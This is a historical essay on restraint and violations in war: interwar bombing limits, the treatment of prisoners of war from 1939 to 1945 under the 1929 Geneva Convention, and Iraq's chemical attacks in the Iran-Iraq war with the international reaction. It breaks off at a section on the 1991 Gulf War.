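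Legro responds that Britain had this option because the RAF had spent two decades preparing for it, and that the bombers could instead have attacked the invasion fleet or helped in the war at sea. He also argues that Churchill doubted the value of bombing civilians until he became prime minister in May 1940 and began hearing the RAF's advice. This is only partly convincing, because Churchill's objection to unrestricted bombing on 7 May was strategic. He thought Germany had the stronger air force, and France's defeat could have changed his mind without the RAF's advice.

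German restraint also made strategic sense. Hitler hoped for peace with Britain so that he could turn east, and in May and June his bombers were busy in France. Legro points out that the limits continued after July, when it was clear that Britain would fight on. But Germany had to defeat the RAF before it could invade, so bombing cities would still have been a distraction. Once Hitler decided to attack London, the Luftwaffe bombed British cities for months, despite its supposed preference for supporting armies.

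In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Legro extends the theory from accidents to governments' deliberate choices about restraint. The American submarine order is a difficult case for this broader claim. By his own account, the US Navy had neglected submarines between the wars despite their potential value against Japan, so its culture should have favoured keeping the Protocol, but it abandoned the rule on the first day of the war. Another political scientist, Michael Desch, argues in *Culture Clash* that cultural theories can supplement but not replace realist ones, which explain policy by power and security. The American decision fits his view, since Japan's dependence on shipping gave the navy a strong reason to attack merchant ships whatever its officers had thought of submarines.

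## Prisoners of war on the Western and Eastern Fronts, 1939–1945

Britain and Germany gave up their limits on submarines and bombing within about a year, but they mostly kept the rules on prisoners of war until 1945. Germany rejected those rules in its war with the Soviet Union, and more than half of the Soviet soldiers it captured died. Because Germany mostly followed the rules with one enemy while rejecting them with another, we can compare possible explanations for its conduct more closely than in most cases.

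### The 1929 convention

In the First World War, enemies had to negotiate many details of prisoners' treatment while they were fighting, because the Hague regulations were vague. In July 1929 governments agreed on more precise rules at Geneva. The *Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (ICRC, 1929) requires a captor to protect prisoners from violence, insults and public curiosity, and to give them rations equivalent to those of its own soldiers at home bases. The captor may put captured ordinary soldiers to work, but not on munitions, on transport for combat units or on anything dangerous. Article 2 forbids reprisals against prisoners, whereas many parties to the Geneva Protocol had reserved the right to answer gas with gas.

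Because a government could not inspect the enemy's camps itself, the 1929 Geneva Convention relied on protecting powers, neutral states that looked after a belligerent's interests in the enemy's country. Their delegates could enter any place that held prisoners and speak with the prisoners, usually without witnesses. The International Committee of the Red Cross could also visit if the belligerents consented. Each side had to report whom it had captured and let prisoners receive letters and parcels.

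Unlike the gas Declaration of 1899, the 1929 convention stayed binding between its parties even if a non-party was also fighting (Article 82). It therefore bound Germany and Britain to each other but did not protect Soviet soldiers, because the Soviet Union had not joined. Moscow objected to the convention's different treatment of officers and men, according to Morrow's *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (2001). Article 96 required a year's notice for withdrawal and barred a party from withdrawing during a war in which it was fighting.

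### How many died

Morrow compiled these death rates in captivity from several historians.

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | about 60% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | United States and Commonwealth | under 1% |

A Soviet soldier in German hands was about fifteen times as likely to die as an American or British one. The best-known estimate, by the historian Christian Streit, is that about 3.3 million of 5.7 million Soviet prisoners died, or 58 per cent. Lower estimates put the deaths nearer 2.5 million. For Germans in Soviet hands, the low figure is close to the one in Soviet records, which list about 360,000 deaths among 2.4 million registered prisoners. Higher estimates add missing soldiers who probably died in captivity, many before they were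 registered. All these rates leave out men killed while trying to surrender.

### Hostages and inspections in the West

Germany and the Western Allies each held thousands of the other's soldiers, and each knew that mistreating them would put its own men at risk. The historian Simon MacKenzie calls this the "mutual hostage factor" in his article *The Treatment of Prisoners of War in World War II* (1994). American courts, for example, sentenced German prisoners to death for murdering fellow prisoners they considered disloyal to the Nazis, but the United States did not carry out the sentences until the war was over.

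Germany captured about 40,000 British soldiers in 1940, while Britain held few Germans at the time. In October 1941 two hospital ships waited at Newhaven to exchange wounded German prisoners for about 1,500 wounded British ones. Germany halted the exchange at the last moment, apparently because it wanted equal numbers. It still let inspectors and Red Cross parcels into its camps, so reciprocity did not depend on each side holding the same number of prisoners.

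Inspectors could do little about the most dangerous part of captivity, which Morrow places between the time a soldier tried to surrender and the time he reached a holding area behind the lines. German soldiers often killed American prisoners who carried German belongings, because they assumed the Americans had taken them from dead Germans. German military law forbade soldiers to surrender until they had fired all their ammunition, which enraged the Americans they had been shooting at moments earlier.

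The convention also allowed some harsh treatment. It placed prisoners under the captor's law, so German courts martial could convict them of insulting Hitler and send them to brutal prisons. *The treatment of western prisoners of war in Nazi Germany* (2021) treats this as a challenge to explanations based on reciprocity, since Britain and America had no comparable offences or prisons to respond with.

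### The shackling dispute

In 1942 Britain and Germany both broke the ban on reprisals against prisoners. On 19 August British and Canadian troops raided Dieppe, on the French coast. The Germans took about 2,000 of them prisoner and found an order to tie up captured Germans so that they could not destroy documents. In Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind*, the Canadian gunner Roland Gravel recalls orders to tie prisoners' thumbs behind their backs and loop the cord around their necks. Germany threatened to shackle the men taken at Dieppe, but dropped the threat when Britain denied that such an order existed and promised to cancel any that came to light.

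On the night of 3–4 October, British commandos raided Sark, one of the Channel Islands. The Germans later found that four of their engineers, shot while trying to escape, had their hands bound. Malpass (2016), in a doctoral thesis on British attitudes to German prisoners, uses cabinet papers to trace what followed. The War Office argued that the convention did not expressly forbid tying men on the battlefield to stop them escaping, and that this was kinder than shooting them. On 8 October the cabinet decided that if Germany shackled the Dieppe prisoners, Britain would chain an equal number of Germans. The next day Germany announced that it had shackled 107 officers and 1,269 other men, and that it would chain three times as many if Britain did the same. Britain went ahead, and according to Time's *Men in Manacles*, officials in Britain and Canada searched jails and courthouses for 1,376 pairs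 of handcuffs.

Churchill had reason to expect that Britain would lose a contest of reprisals. He had read a report on reprisals in the First World War and concluded that the Nazis would go further than the British public would tolerate. In 1915 the Admiralty had segregated captured U-boat crews as suspected war criminals. Germany responded by moving British prisoners from prominent families into ordinary prisons, and the Admiralty gave way under pressure from Parliament.

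The British public largely disliked the chaining of prisoners in 1942. J. W. Seddon, a retired naval commander, wrote to a local newspaper that the convention ruled out any retaliation against helpless prisoners, and suggested destroying a small German city instead. Few people seem to have shared his preference, but his letter shows that someone could firmly accept one limit while rejecting another.

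By 19 October Germany had not answered a British offer, sent through Switzerland, for both sides to remove the shackles, according to a press cutting in the IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains* (1942). In Canada, which held most of the German prisoners, some guards loosened the restraints or pretended to drop the keys. Britain and Canada stopped shackling prisoners on 12 December without waiting for Germany. German camps officially continued for much longer, but according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*, many eventually just left a pile of shackles in the prisoners' hut.

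Zayas (1989), in *The Shackling of Prisoners*, credits the Red Cross with ending the reprisals, while Malpass stresses public opinion in Britain and the Dominions. Both explanations fit the decision of December 1942 better than the threat of further retaliation does, since Germany had shown it was willing to chain more men. The dispute damaged relations between the two governments over prisoners, but neither stopped food, mail or inspections because of it.

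### Murders and the proposal of 1945

German leaders committed far worse violations in secret. On 18 October 1942, during the shackling dispute, Hitler ordered his forces to kill Allied commandos even if they wore uniform or tried to surrender. He began the order, reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), by accusing the Allies of fighting outside the Geneva Conventions. Like Italy's claim of reprisal in Ethiopia, this justification was unconvincing, because Germany kept the order secret.

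In March 1944 the German high command issued the "Bullet" decree, under which the security police were to take recaptured officers and sergeants to the Mauthausen concentration camp and shoot them. The decree exempted British and American prisoners, whose governments could retaliate. But that same month Hitler ordered the killing of fifty Royal Air Force officers who had escaped from a camp at Sagan in Silesia. The judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, reproduced on the French history website PHDN, also describes German civilians killing airmen who had come down in Germany. The police had instructions not to interfere, and the Ministry of Justice was told that nobody should be prosecuted, so the government could encourage murder without ordering its own soldiers to commit it.

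Britain announced the Sagan murders in May 1944 and promised to punish those responsible after the war. Malpass finds no public calls to mistreat German prisoners in return. By then Britain and the United States expected to win and could wait for a trial, so they had less reason to retaliate against the prisoners they held.

After Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels urged Hitler to renounce the Geneva Convention and shoot Allied prisoners. The idea also interested Hitler because German soldiers in the West were surrendering readily, and he thought they would fight harder if they expected the Allies to retaliate against prisoners. His military advisers replied that the disadvantages would outweigh the advantages, and he did not renounce the convention. Dönitz reportedly added that it would be better to take any necessary measures without warning and keep up appearances.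 The proposal was legally pointless, because Article 96 would have kept Germany bound until it had sent its prisoners home. But it could have put prisoners in far greater danger, since both sides would have lost their main reason to protect them.

### Plans for the war in the East

Germany planned to kill some Soviet prisoners before it invaded the Soviet Union. On 30 March 1941, almost three months before the invasion, Hitler told his generals that they must abandon the idea of comradeship between soldiers. Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war* quotes the notes of General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, on this speech. By May the high command was preparing orders to kill political commissars, the Communist Party's representatives in the Red Army, instead of treating them as prisoners of war.

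On 17 July 1941, less than four weeks after the German invasion, the Soviet government told Germany through Sweden that it would observe the Hague regulations on land warfare if Germany did so too. The regulations contained basic rules on prisoners but no system of camp inspections. Germany did not take up the offer, and it is unclear how much the Soviet government expected from it. According to Papers Past's *Recognition Refused*, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, refused that same month to recognise German hospital ships in the Baltic and the Arctic because he did not believe Germany would keep its agreements.

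The United States, still neutral, asked Moscow after 9 August whether it meant to observe the 1929 convention. Ambassador Laurence Steinhardt reported that autumn, in the telegram *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State*, that he had received no reply. The US State Department also suggested that if the Soviet Union would not join the convention, it could declare that it would apply such rules if its enemies did the same. Stalin had little sympathy for captured soldiers. In August he issued Order 270, which called those who surrendered traitors and threatened their wives with prison.

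On 8 September 1941 General Hermann Reinecke, who was in charge of prisoners of war at the German high command, issued rules for the camps. In them he declared that Soviet soldiers had lost any claim to honourable treatment under the Geneva Convention. He ordered guards to shoot escaping prisoners without warning and threatened to punish guards who used their weapons too little.

A week later Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, protested. He accepted that the 1929 convention did not bind Germany and the Soviet Union towards each other, but argued that general international law still protected prisoners. Since the eighteenth century, he wrote, states had come to accept that captivity was "neither revenge nor punishment, but solely protective custody", meant only to keep soldiers from returning to the fight. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command,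 wrote on the memorandum that these objections came from a chivalrous idea of war, whereas this war was "the destruction of an ideology", and he approved the measures. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Canaris had stated the law correctly.

Canaris had already tried practical arguments in about July 1941, when he sent his subordinate Erwin Lahousen to a meeting with Reinecke and the security police to get the killing orders cancelled or softened. Lahousen failed too. According to a transcript on PHDN, he later testified that Canaris chose him partly because a subordinate could use stronger language than a department head.

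### Starvation and Soviet captivity

Most of the Soviet prisoners who died in 1941 starved, froze, fell ill or collapsed on long marches, rather than being shot. In November 1941 General Eduard Wagner, who was responsible for the German army's supplies, told other officers that prisoners who did not work would have to starve. About two million prisoners were dead by February 1942.

Molotov protested to all the non-Axis governments that month. A German communiqué, reported in the Gisborne Herald's *Nazi “Contempt* (1941), dismissed his note as an attempt to stop Soviet soldiers from deserting. If the Soviet leaders had this motive, German conduct helped them, since a soldier who expected to starve in captivity had less reason to surrender.

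Soviet troops also killed many captives in the first part of the war. *The Red Army and German POWs* quotes a claim that they usually shot prisoners immediately or after questioning, and criticises the Soviet accounts that denied such crimes or dismissed them as local excesses. Ordinary soldiers understood that killings on one side encouraged killings on the other. A German who watched the SS shoot nearly 300 Soviet prisoners said it was clear that German captives would suffer for it.

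The Soviet Union later kept a far larger share of its prisoners alive than Germany did, though its camps were also deadly. Fewer than 6,000 of the about 91,000 Germans it captured at the end of the battle of Stalingrad came home. Many were already starving or sick when they surrendered, and Soviet civilians were short of food too. Scarcity therefore explains more of the deaths in Soviet camps than in German ones.

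### Testing the explanations

Germany's treatment of prisoners varied by group, which helps to separate the possible causes. For each group, the table below lists its legal position, Nazi racial views of it, and the means its own side had to influence Germany.

| Prisoners in German hands | Convention bound both sides | Nazi racial contempt | Means of influence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
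| British and American | Yes | Little | German prisoners | Mostly kept the rules |
| Jewish soldiers in Western armies | Yes | Extreme | German prisoners | Mostly kept the rules |
| French, after June 1940 | Yes | Little | Labour and political cooperation | Most survived |
| Polish, captured in 1939 | Yes | Strong | Almost none | Poor |
| Polish, serving with the Western Allies | Yes | Strong | German prisoners held by Britain | Same as British |
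| Soviet | No | Strong | Very little in 1941 | About 60% died |

The Soviet Union's failure to ratify the convention gave Germany an excuse for mistreating Soviet prisoners, but it was probably not the main cause. Keitel testified at Nuremberg that Hitler had often mentioned it, and also cited ideology, according to TracesOfWar's *Morning session April 5, part 1*. His 1941 note, which refers only to ideology, is better evidence than testimony he gave while facing a possible death sentence. Germany also mistreated the Polish soldiers it captured in 1939, although Poland had joined the convention.

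Racial ideology explains much of what Germany wanted to do, but it does not explain when Germany held back. Jacques finds in *A ‘Most Astonishing’ Circumstance* that Germany, while murdering Jewish civilians across Europe, treated more than 60,000 Jewish soldiers from the American, British and French forces in accordance with the convention, and that most of these soldiers got home alive.

Germany's treatment of Polish prisoners is the clearest evidence that hostages mattered. Some Polish soldiers reached the West and fought alongside the Allies. When Germany captured them, it housed them with British and French prisoners and gave them the same Red Cross parcels. Britain had warned that it regarded Poles in its army as its own men. Morrow notes that Germany kept these prisoners apart from the Poles it had captured in 1939, even when the Red Cross pressed it to put the two groups together.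 Both groups were of the same race and covered by the same law, but only the Poles who had fought alongside the Allies had a protector that held German prisoners.

The survival of most French prisoners is harder to explain this way, because France had to release its German prisoners under the armistice of 1940. But France could still offer Germany workers. *Prisoners of War and the German Women* describes an agreement under which Germany released one prisoner for every three French civilians who went to work in German industry. Nazi leaders also viewed the French differently from Slavs and so had less wish to harm them.

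In 1941 the Soviet Union had almost no means of restraining Germany. It held few German prisoners, and Hitler expected to win within months, so in the repeated game he put little weight on later retaliation. However, the hostage explanation does not account for what followed. By 1943 the Soviet Union held many more Germans, but Germany still refused to apply the convention. Soviet prisoners' death rate did fall, though it stayed extremely high, and Pathe attributes the change to Germany's need for workers after Stalingrad. In German mines, Soviet prisoners could do useful work only after managers gave them better food and shorter hours.

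German commanders faced real shortages in 1941, when they captured whole armies in a few weeks. But their plan depended on encircling such armies, so they could have prepared for prisoners. Scarcity killed so many Soviet prisoners because German leaders decided that the prisoners should be the ones to go without. Britain faced a smaller shortage in February 1945, when its army camps in north-west Europe had room for 39,000 Germans and held 56,700, with diphtheria in the area. The cabinet at once agreed to move 7,500 of them to Britain, although accommodation there was so short that the war secretary had warned that prisoners might have to spend the winter in tents, in breach of the convention.

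Japan had signed the 1929 convention but not ratified it. The US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union* records that the United States and Japan nevertheless agreed to apply it to each other's prisoners. Japan then kept the Red Cross away from many of the soldiers it captured early in the war, and the Allies took months or years to learn how badly it was treating them. Japanese soldiers learned that their families would regard them as dead if they surrendered, so few did, and their government had little interest in those who were captured. The Allies therefore had almost no prisoners they could use as leverage. Tradition alone cannot explain Japan's conduct, because Japan had treated Russian prisoners well in 1904–1905 and German prisoners well in the First World War, when it wanted Western approval.

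### What the 1949 convention changed

The 1929 convention already banned reprisals and required parties to respect its rules "in all circumstances". The August 1949 convention mainly closed gaps that the war had exposed. It covers any armed conflict between parties, whether or not they have declared war (HRITC, *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, 1949). It also binds a party towards an enemy that has not joined, if that enemy accepts and applies the rules. Had this clause existed in 1941, the Soviet Union could have gained the convention's protection without ratifying it, though Hitler would hardly have been more willing to comply.

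Other changes addressed particular abuses. Guards must warn an escaping prisoner before firing, and rations must keep prisoners healthy and prevent weight loss, however little the captor's own troops receive. Courts must take into account that a prisoner owes the captor no allegiance. States must search for people suspected of the most serious crimes against prisoners and bring them to trial.

The Allies had denied prisoner-of-war status to many of the Germans and Japanese who surrendered in 1945. The 1949 convention therefore protects soldiers who have "fallen into the power" of the enemy. According to a commentary quoted in *Geneva Convention on Prisoners of War (1929)*, this phrase includes soldiers who surrender en masse. For civil wars, the convention sets a minimum standard of humane treatment without discrimination by race or religion. It also requires captors to send prisoners home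 when active fighting ends, whereas the 1929 text had allowed captors to wait for a peace treaty. The Soviet Union ratified the new convention in 1954, while it still held thousands of German prisoners from the war.

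## Iraq's chemical attacks and the international reaction, 1980–1989

Iran joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931, according to SIPRI's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988*, so the ban on gas bound both countries when they went to war in September 1980. By 1983 at the latest, Iraq was attacking Iranian troops with lethal gas, and it continued until the war ended in August 1988. For most of that time, Iran had no lethal gas of its own. UN experts confirmed the attacks in March 1984, but other governments did little to punish Iraq.

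### From tear gas to nerve agents

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, expected to defeat Iran in five days. By early 1982 his army was on the defensive against massed infantry attacks, in which Iran often used unarmed boys. That June he announced a withdrawal from Iran and called for a ceasefire, but Iran's leaders decided to keep fighting until they overthrew him (*Part II*, a Wilson Center article on Iranian chemical weapons).

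Iraq's Ministry of Defence had already set up a gas warfare programme, Project 922, in June 1981 to offset Iran's larger manpower. The programme bought equipment in the name of a State Establishment for Pesticide Production, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that later inspected Iraq.

The Iraqi army used tear gas several times in 1982. The CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1986) dates the first mustard gas attack to August 1983, but Iraq may have used mustard gas earlier. UNMOVIC's *The Chemical Weapons Programme* states that a small plant near Baghdad produced up to a few hundred kilograms of the gas a day in 1981 and 1982, and that Iraqi forces used it in battle. In November 1983 mustard gas injured several hundred Iranians and helped stop their attack. In February 1984 Iraq warned in a press release that "for every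 harmful insect there is an insecticide". On 17 March Iraqi forces used tabun, a nerve agent that Germany had stockpiled in the Second World War.

Iraq was not yet good at using chemical weapons. Its troops sometimes released gas when the wind was blowing towards them, and its pilots dropped chemical bombs from 3,000 to 4,000 metres to avoid being shot down. Saddam had encouraged this caution by dictating tactics himself. In February and March 1986 Iraq used at least 100 tons of gas and caused about 8,000 casualties, but did not stop the Iranian advance. In November 1986 the CIA concluded that gas would probably not be a major factor in the war's outcome.

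Iraqi methods then improved. The CIA's *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*, a research paper of August 1990, attributes this partly to a decision in 1986 to let corps commanders order gas attacks themselves. From late 1986 Iraqi forces gassed Iranian staging areas before Iranian offensives could begin. In the spring and summer of 1988 they opened their own offensives with massed nerve agent strikes. They fired sarin, which evaporates quickly, at positions they meant to capture, and used mustard gas to block movement. German gunners had used short-lived gases and mustard gas in much the same way in March 1918.

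### Quantities and casualties

Iraq later declared its production to UN inspectors. The table gives UNMOVIC's figures in metric tons.

| Year | Mustard gas made | Tabun made | Sarin made | All agents loaded into weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 150 | – | – | 63 |
| 1984 | 240 | 60 | 5 | 247 |
| 1985 | 350 | 70 | 30 | 345 |
| 1986 | 350 | 80 | 40 | 324 |
| 1987 | 899 | – | 209 | 1,174 |
| 1988 | 494 | – | 394 | 917 |

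In 1987 and 1988, Iraq loaded about two-thirds of the chemical agent that it put into weapons during these six years. Iraq declared that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun, in 19,500 bombs, 54,000 shells and 27,000 rockets (Wilson Center's *Part I*). The total of 2,540 tons is more than three times the Soviet estimate for Ethiopia, but only about 2 per cent of what the armies of the First World War used.

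These are Iraq's own figures, and inspectors had reason to doubt some of them. An Iraqi air force document indicated that its aircraft had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs, not the 19,500 Iraq had reported. Either the larger number was wrong or some 6,500 bombs were missing.

An estimated 100,000 Iranians were exposed to Iraqi gas, and nearly 30,000 were still receiving follow-up treatment more than three decades later. Exposure covers much more than death or serious injury, so the 100,000 figure is not directly comparable with the casualty totals of earlier wars. Iraq also injured many of its own soldiers through leaks, loading accidents and changes of wind.

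### Attacks on civilians

In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht with mustard gas. The attack killed 130 people and injured 8,000, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devasted Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024). The article calls this the first chemical attack aimed at a purely civilian population, but Italian aircraft had sprayed the Ethiopian town of Korem with chemical agents in 1936.

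The deadliest attack hit Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq. Iranian troops and Kurdish rebels had almost captured the town by the night of 15 March 1988. The next day, Iraqi forces shelled it and dropped incendiary bombs, then used gas from mid-afternoon. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* lists mustard gas and sarin among the agents. The usual estimate of about 5,000 dead is not based on a complete body count.

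The attack on Halabja came during Anfal, a campaign against the Kurds that lasted from February to September 1988. Iraqi forces used gas on villages and then rounded up the people who fled. Estimates of the campaign's dead range from 50,000 to more than 180,000, most of them shot rather than gassed. The campaign continued after the ceasefire with Iran, so military need cannot fully explain it.

Soon after Halabja, some American officials blamed Iran. Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 are evidence against this claim. The Wilson Center's *Part III*, which draws on nearly 300 pages of these records, finds no attempt in them to attribute Halabja to Iran. The nearest Iranian gas attack that Iraqi intelligence recorded came two weeks later and involved twenty shells fired at an Iraqi division. Iraqi officials wanted to show that both sides used gas, so they would hardly have left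 out the largest case if they had believed Iran was responsible.

### Did gas decide the war?

By 1990 the CIA had changed its view and concluded that the success of Iraq's 1988 offensives had prompted Iran to accept a ceasefire, and that massed nerve agent strikes had been an integral part of those offensives. The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who led the American search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Saddam and many other Iraqis believed gas had saved the country.

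A declassified American military study on GulfLINK (1996) is more sceptical. It notes that gas works well only in certain weather and terrain, and it questions a famous report that Iraq gassed an Iranian headquarters at Al Faw in 1988. Iraqi troops captured the headquarters within 38 minutes of the start of the attack, and the study suggests fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel, as a more interesting possibility. But the Iraqi general Ra'ad al-Hamdani later said that gas used on the Al Faw peninsula that year had blown back over Iraqi lines, so the army probably did use gas in the battle, even if not on the headquarters.

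The effect of gas is also hard to separate from that of American help. GBH's *New Details On How U.S. Helped Saddam As He Gassed Iran* (2013) summarises a *Foreign Policy* report on four major Iraqi offensives in early 1988. Iraq used mustard gas and sarin before each one, but it also relied on American satellite images and maps. At the same time, Iraq was firing missiles at Iranian cities, and the US Navy was protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf from Iranian attacks. Gas clearly helped Iraq survive the middle years of the war, and it probably helped Iraq complete its last offensives faster and with fewer losses. The evidence does not show that Iran would have fought on if Iraq had not used gas.

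### The United Nations response

On 3 November 1983, Iran complained to the United Nations about Iraqi gas attacks. The Geneva Protocol had no procedure to follow, so Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent experts on his own initiative. In March 1984 they examined Iranian patients with injuries consistent with mustard gas, and tests on Iraqi bombs found mustard gas and tabun. The League of Nations had never obtained such proof in Ethiopia.

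Further missions followed in 1986 and 1987, and three more in 1988. They found that Iraq was using more and more gas. The Security Council reacted slowly and usually avoided naming Iraq.

| Date | Action | Named Iraq as the user? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Council statement condemned the use of chemical weapons | No |
| February 1986 | Resolution 582 deplored their use, along with other violations by the two sides | No |
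| March 1986 | Council statement condemned their use after the second UN mission | Yes |
| May 1988 | Resolution 612 condemned their continued use and told both sides to refrain | No |
| August 1988 | Resolution 620 promised to consider measures against any future user | No |

The Council did not threaten action until Resolution 620, which it adopted six days after the ceasefire began, and the threat covered only future violations.

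In January 1989 France hosted a conference in Paris to restore the authority of the Geneva Protocol. The 149 participating states reaffirmed the protocol's ban on using gas and called for an early treaty to ban chemical weapons altogether. Their final declaration did not name Iraq.

### What Washington knew and wanted

The US government knew about the attacks. In March 1984 the CIA reported that Iraq had begun using nerve agents, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That year Rick Francona, an American intelligence officer who was then an air attaché in Jordan, also saw clear evidence that Iraq had used tabun.

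Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Documents Show Embrace of Saddam Hussein in Early 1980s* (2003) show that American leaders feared an Iraqi collapse and gave priority to protecting their allies and access to oil. President Ronald Reagan's directive of 26 November 1983 on the war discussed oil supplies and military cooperation at length but, as the National Security Archive notes, did not mention chemical weapons. Reagan's envoy Donald Rumsfeld met Saddam that December but did not raise the subject with him.

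In March 1984 the United States publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas. Rumsfeld returned to Baghdad that month, partly to ease the strain this had caused. A cable quoted in *Rumsfeld in Iraq* (2003) told him that the statement did not signal a change of policy, and that the American wish for better relations was "undiminished".

The Iran Times points out that these papers do not show that Washington approved of gas, in reply to an Iranian news agency's claim that they proved American support for the attacks. American officials objected to gas, but they cared more about preventing an Iranian victory. Iran had taken American diplomats hostage, attacked neutral ships and refused to end the war, so few governments would take its side.

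The Wilson Center argues that the United States had little or no influence over Iraq's use of gas. Saddam distrusted the Americans and believed his country's survival was at stake. But by 1988 Washington was giving him intelligence that his army needed, and there is little sign that it ever threatened to withhold it. In 1986 the CIA doubted that Iraq would give up gas, "because the political costs of continued CW use have been so small". It warned that armies elsewhere might come to regard chemical weapons as acceptable again.

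### Foreign suppliers and export controls

Iraq could not have built its programme so quickly without foreign help. In the mid-1970s it made contact with about 30 foreign companies and organisations. Egyptian scientists, whose country had used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, helped in the early 1980s, and many of Iraq's own specialists had earned doctorates at a military academy in Moscow. West German businesses then supervised construction of the main factory, near Samarra, using East German designs. The Special Advisor to the DCI names Karl Kolb among the contractors that built the factory's laboratories, storage bunkers and first production buildings.

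Most of the equipment and chemicals also had civilian uses, and Iraq needed pesticides for its farms. Suppliers faced no restrictions until 1984, when the United States and other Western governments began to control exports of the main ingredients. In June 1985 fifteen countries and the European Commission met to coordinate these controls. Australia had proposed the meeting, so the participants became known as the Australia Group.

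By then Iraq had most of its production equipment. The controls slowed Iraq and raised its costs, but it bought what it needed through front companies and began building plants to make the ingredients itself. The controls hindered Iran more, because it started later. Smaller states had foreseen this problem when they opposed a ban on gas exports in 1925.

### Iran's restraint

In April 1984 Iran's ambassador to the UN, Said Rajaie Khorassani, announced that his country could make chemical weapons and might consider using them if Iraq used them again. Iraq did, but Iran had almost no means of carrying out the threat. It later declared it had made 24 tons of mustard agents, all in 1987 and 1988, less than 1 per cent of the gas Iraq declared having used. Iran did attack the Samarra factory with conventional weapons, first with aircraft in the summer of 1985 and then with a Scud missile in October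 1986.

Iranian officials attribute their restraint to a religious ruling by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the country's supreme leader. Nobody has published its text, and Iran's dealings with Libya make the explanation less convincing. In 1987 American and Iraqi intelligence both learned that Iran was trading chemical weapons to Libya for sea mines or Scud missiles. In 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found 517 artillery shells and eight bombs with Persian markings, filled with mustard gas. Iran might have captured the shells from Iraq, but its troops never overran an Iraqi airfield where they could have captured the bombs. The find contradicts Iran's claim that it never put gas into weapons.

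Whether Iran also used gas is still disputed. Iraqi officials repeatedly claimed that Iran had used it first, but their own military intelligence recorded only four Iranian uses before April 1987, all of tear gas and none before 1983. For the following thirteen months it recorded six attacks with mustard gas, one with phosgene and one with an unidentified gas.

UN experts were not convinced that Iran had used mustard gas. In 1987 they found Iraqi soldiers with mustard gas injuries but could not determine whose gas had caused them. The next year Iraq showed them 141 mortar rounds that it said it had captured from Iran. The experts found no mustard gas in the rounds, only water and a chemical related to mustard gas. However, an Iraqi laboratory had tested one of these rounds and found mustard gas with a different composition from Iraq's own.

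Zanders doubts that a few such munitions amount to a capacity for chemical warfare. Michael Eisenstadt, another specialist on Iran's weapons, gives the Iraqi records more weight because officers wrote them to prepare their own troops, not to persuade foreigners. Both may be right, since Iran probably carried out a few small attacks from 1987, after Iraq had been using gas against it for years.

Iran most likely did not make heavier use of chemical weapons because it lacked the capability. Iraqi intelligence also thought that Iran dared not keep large stocks near its guns, where Iraqi aircraft and artillery could hit them. Heavier use would have invited an even larger Iraqi response and weakened Iran's appeals to the UN. Iraqi officers feared a gas attack on Baghdad, which was much closer to the front than Tehran was, but this fear did not stop them from using chemical weapons.

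### Lessons and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq kept developing chemical weapons after the ceasefire. Its wartime nerve agents had spoiled quickly, so it looked for ways to store them longer. It also worked on chemical warheads for ballistic missiles. In April 1990 Saddam publicly presented his chemical weapons as a deterrent to Israel. The CIA nevertheless judged that Iraq would be less willing to use gas first against an enemy with a credible chemical arsenal. In 1991 Iraq did not use gas against the American-led coalition that drove its army out of Kuwait.

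The war showed other governments the weakness of a ban that covered only use and carried no penalty. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva were already working on a broader treaty, and the Iraqi attacks and the Paris conference made their work more urgent. Improving relations between the United States and the Soviet Union probably mattered at least as much, since those two countries had far larger stocks of chemical weapons than Iraq.

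Iraq also became a testing ground for inspection. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical weapons, and the UN recruited many of its inspectors from the experts advising the delegations in Geneva. By 1994 the inspectors had supervised the destruction of 22,000 filled munitions and 690 tons of agent. UNMOVIC concluded from Iraq's purchases that exporters could not rely on a buyer's written assurances unless someone checked on site how the buyer used the goods.

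The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It forbids states to make or own chemical weapons as well as to use them, and an international organisation inspects their factories and the destruction of their stocks. It bans use "under any circumstances", including retaliation in kind for a gas attack, which many parties to the Geneva Protocol had reserved the right to carry out.

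## Why Iraq did not use chemical weapons in the Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, two years after the end of its war with Iran, in which it had used gas heavily. On 17 January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, and in late February its troops drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about four days. By its own count, Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads. It did not use gas on coalition troops either, though it had thousands of chemical weapons.

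### What Iraq had ready

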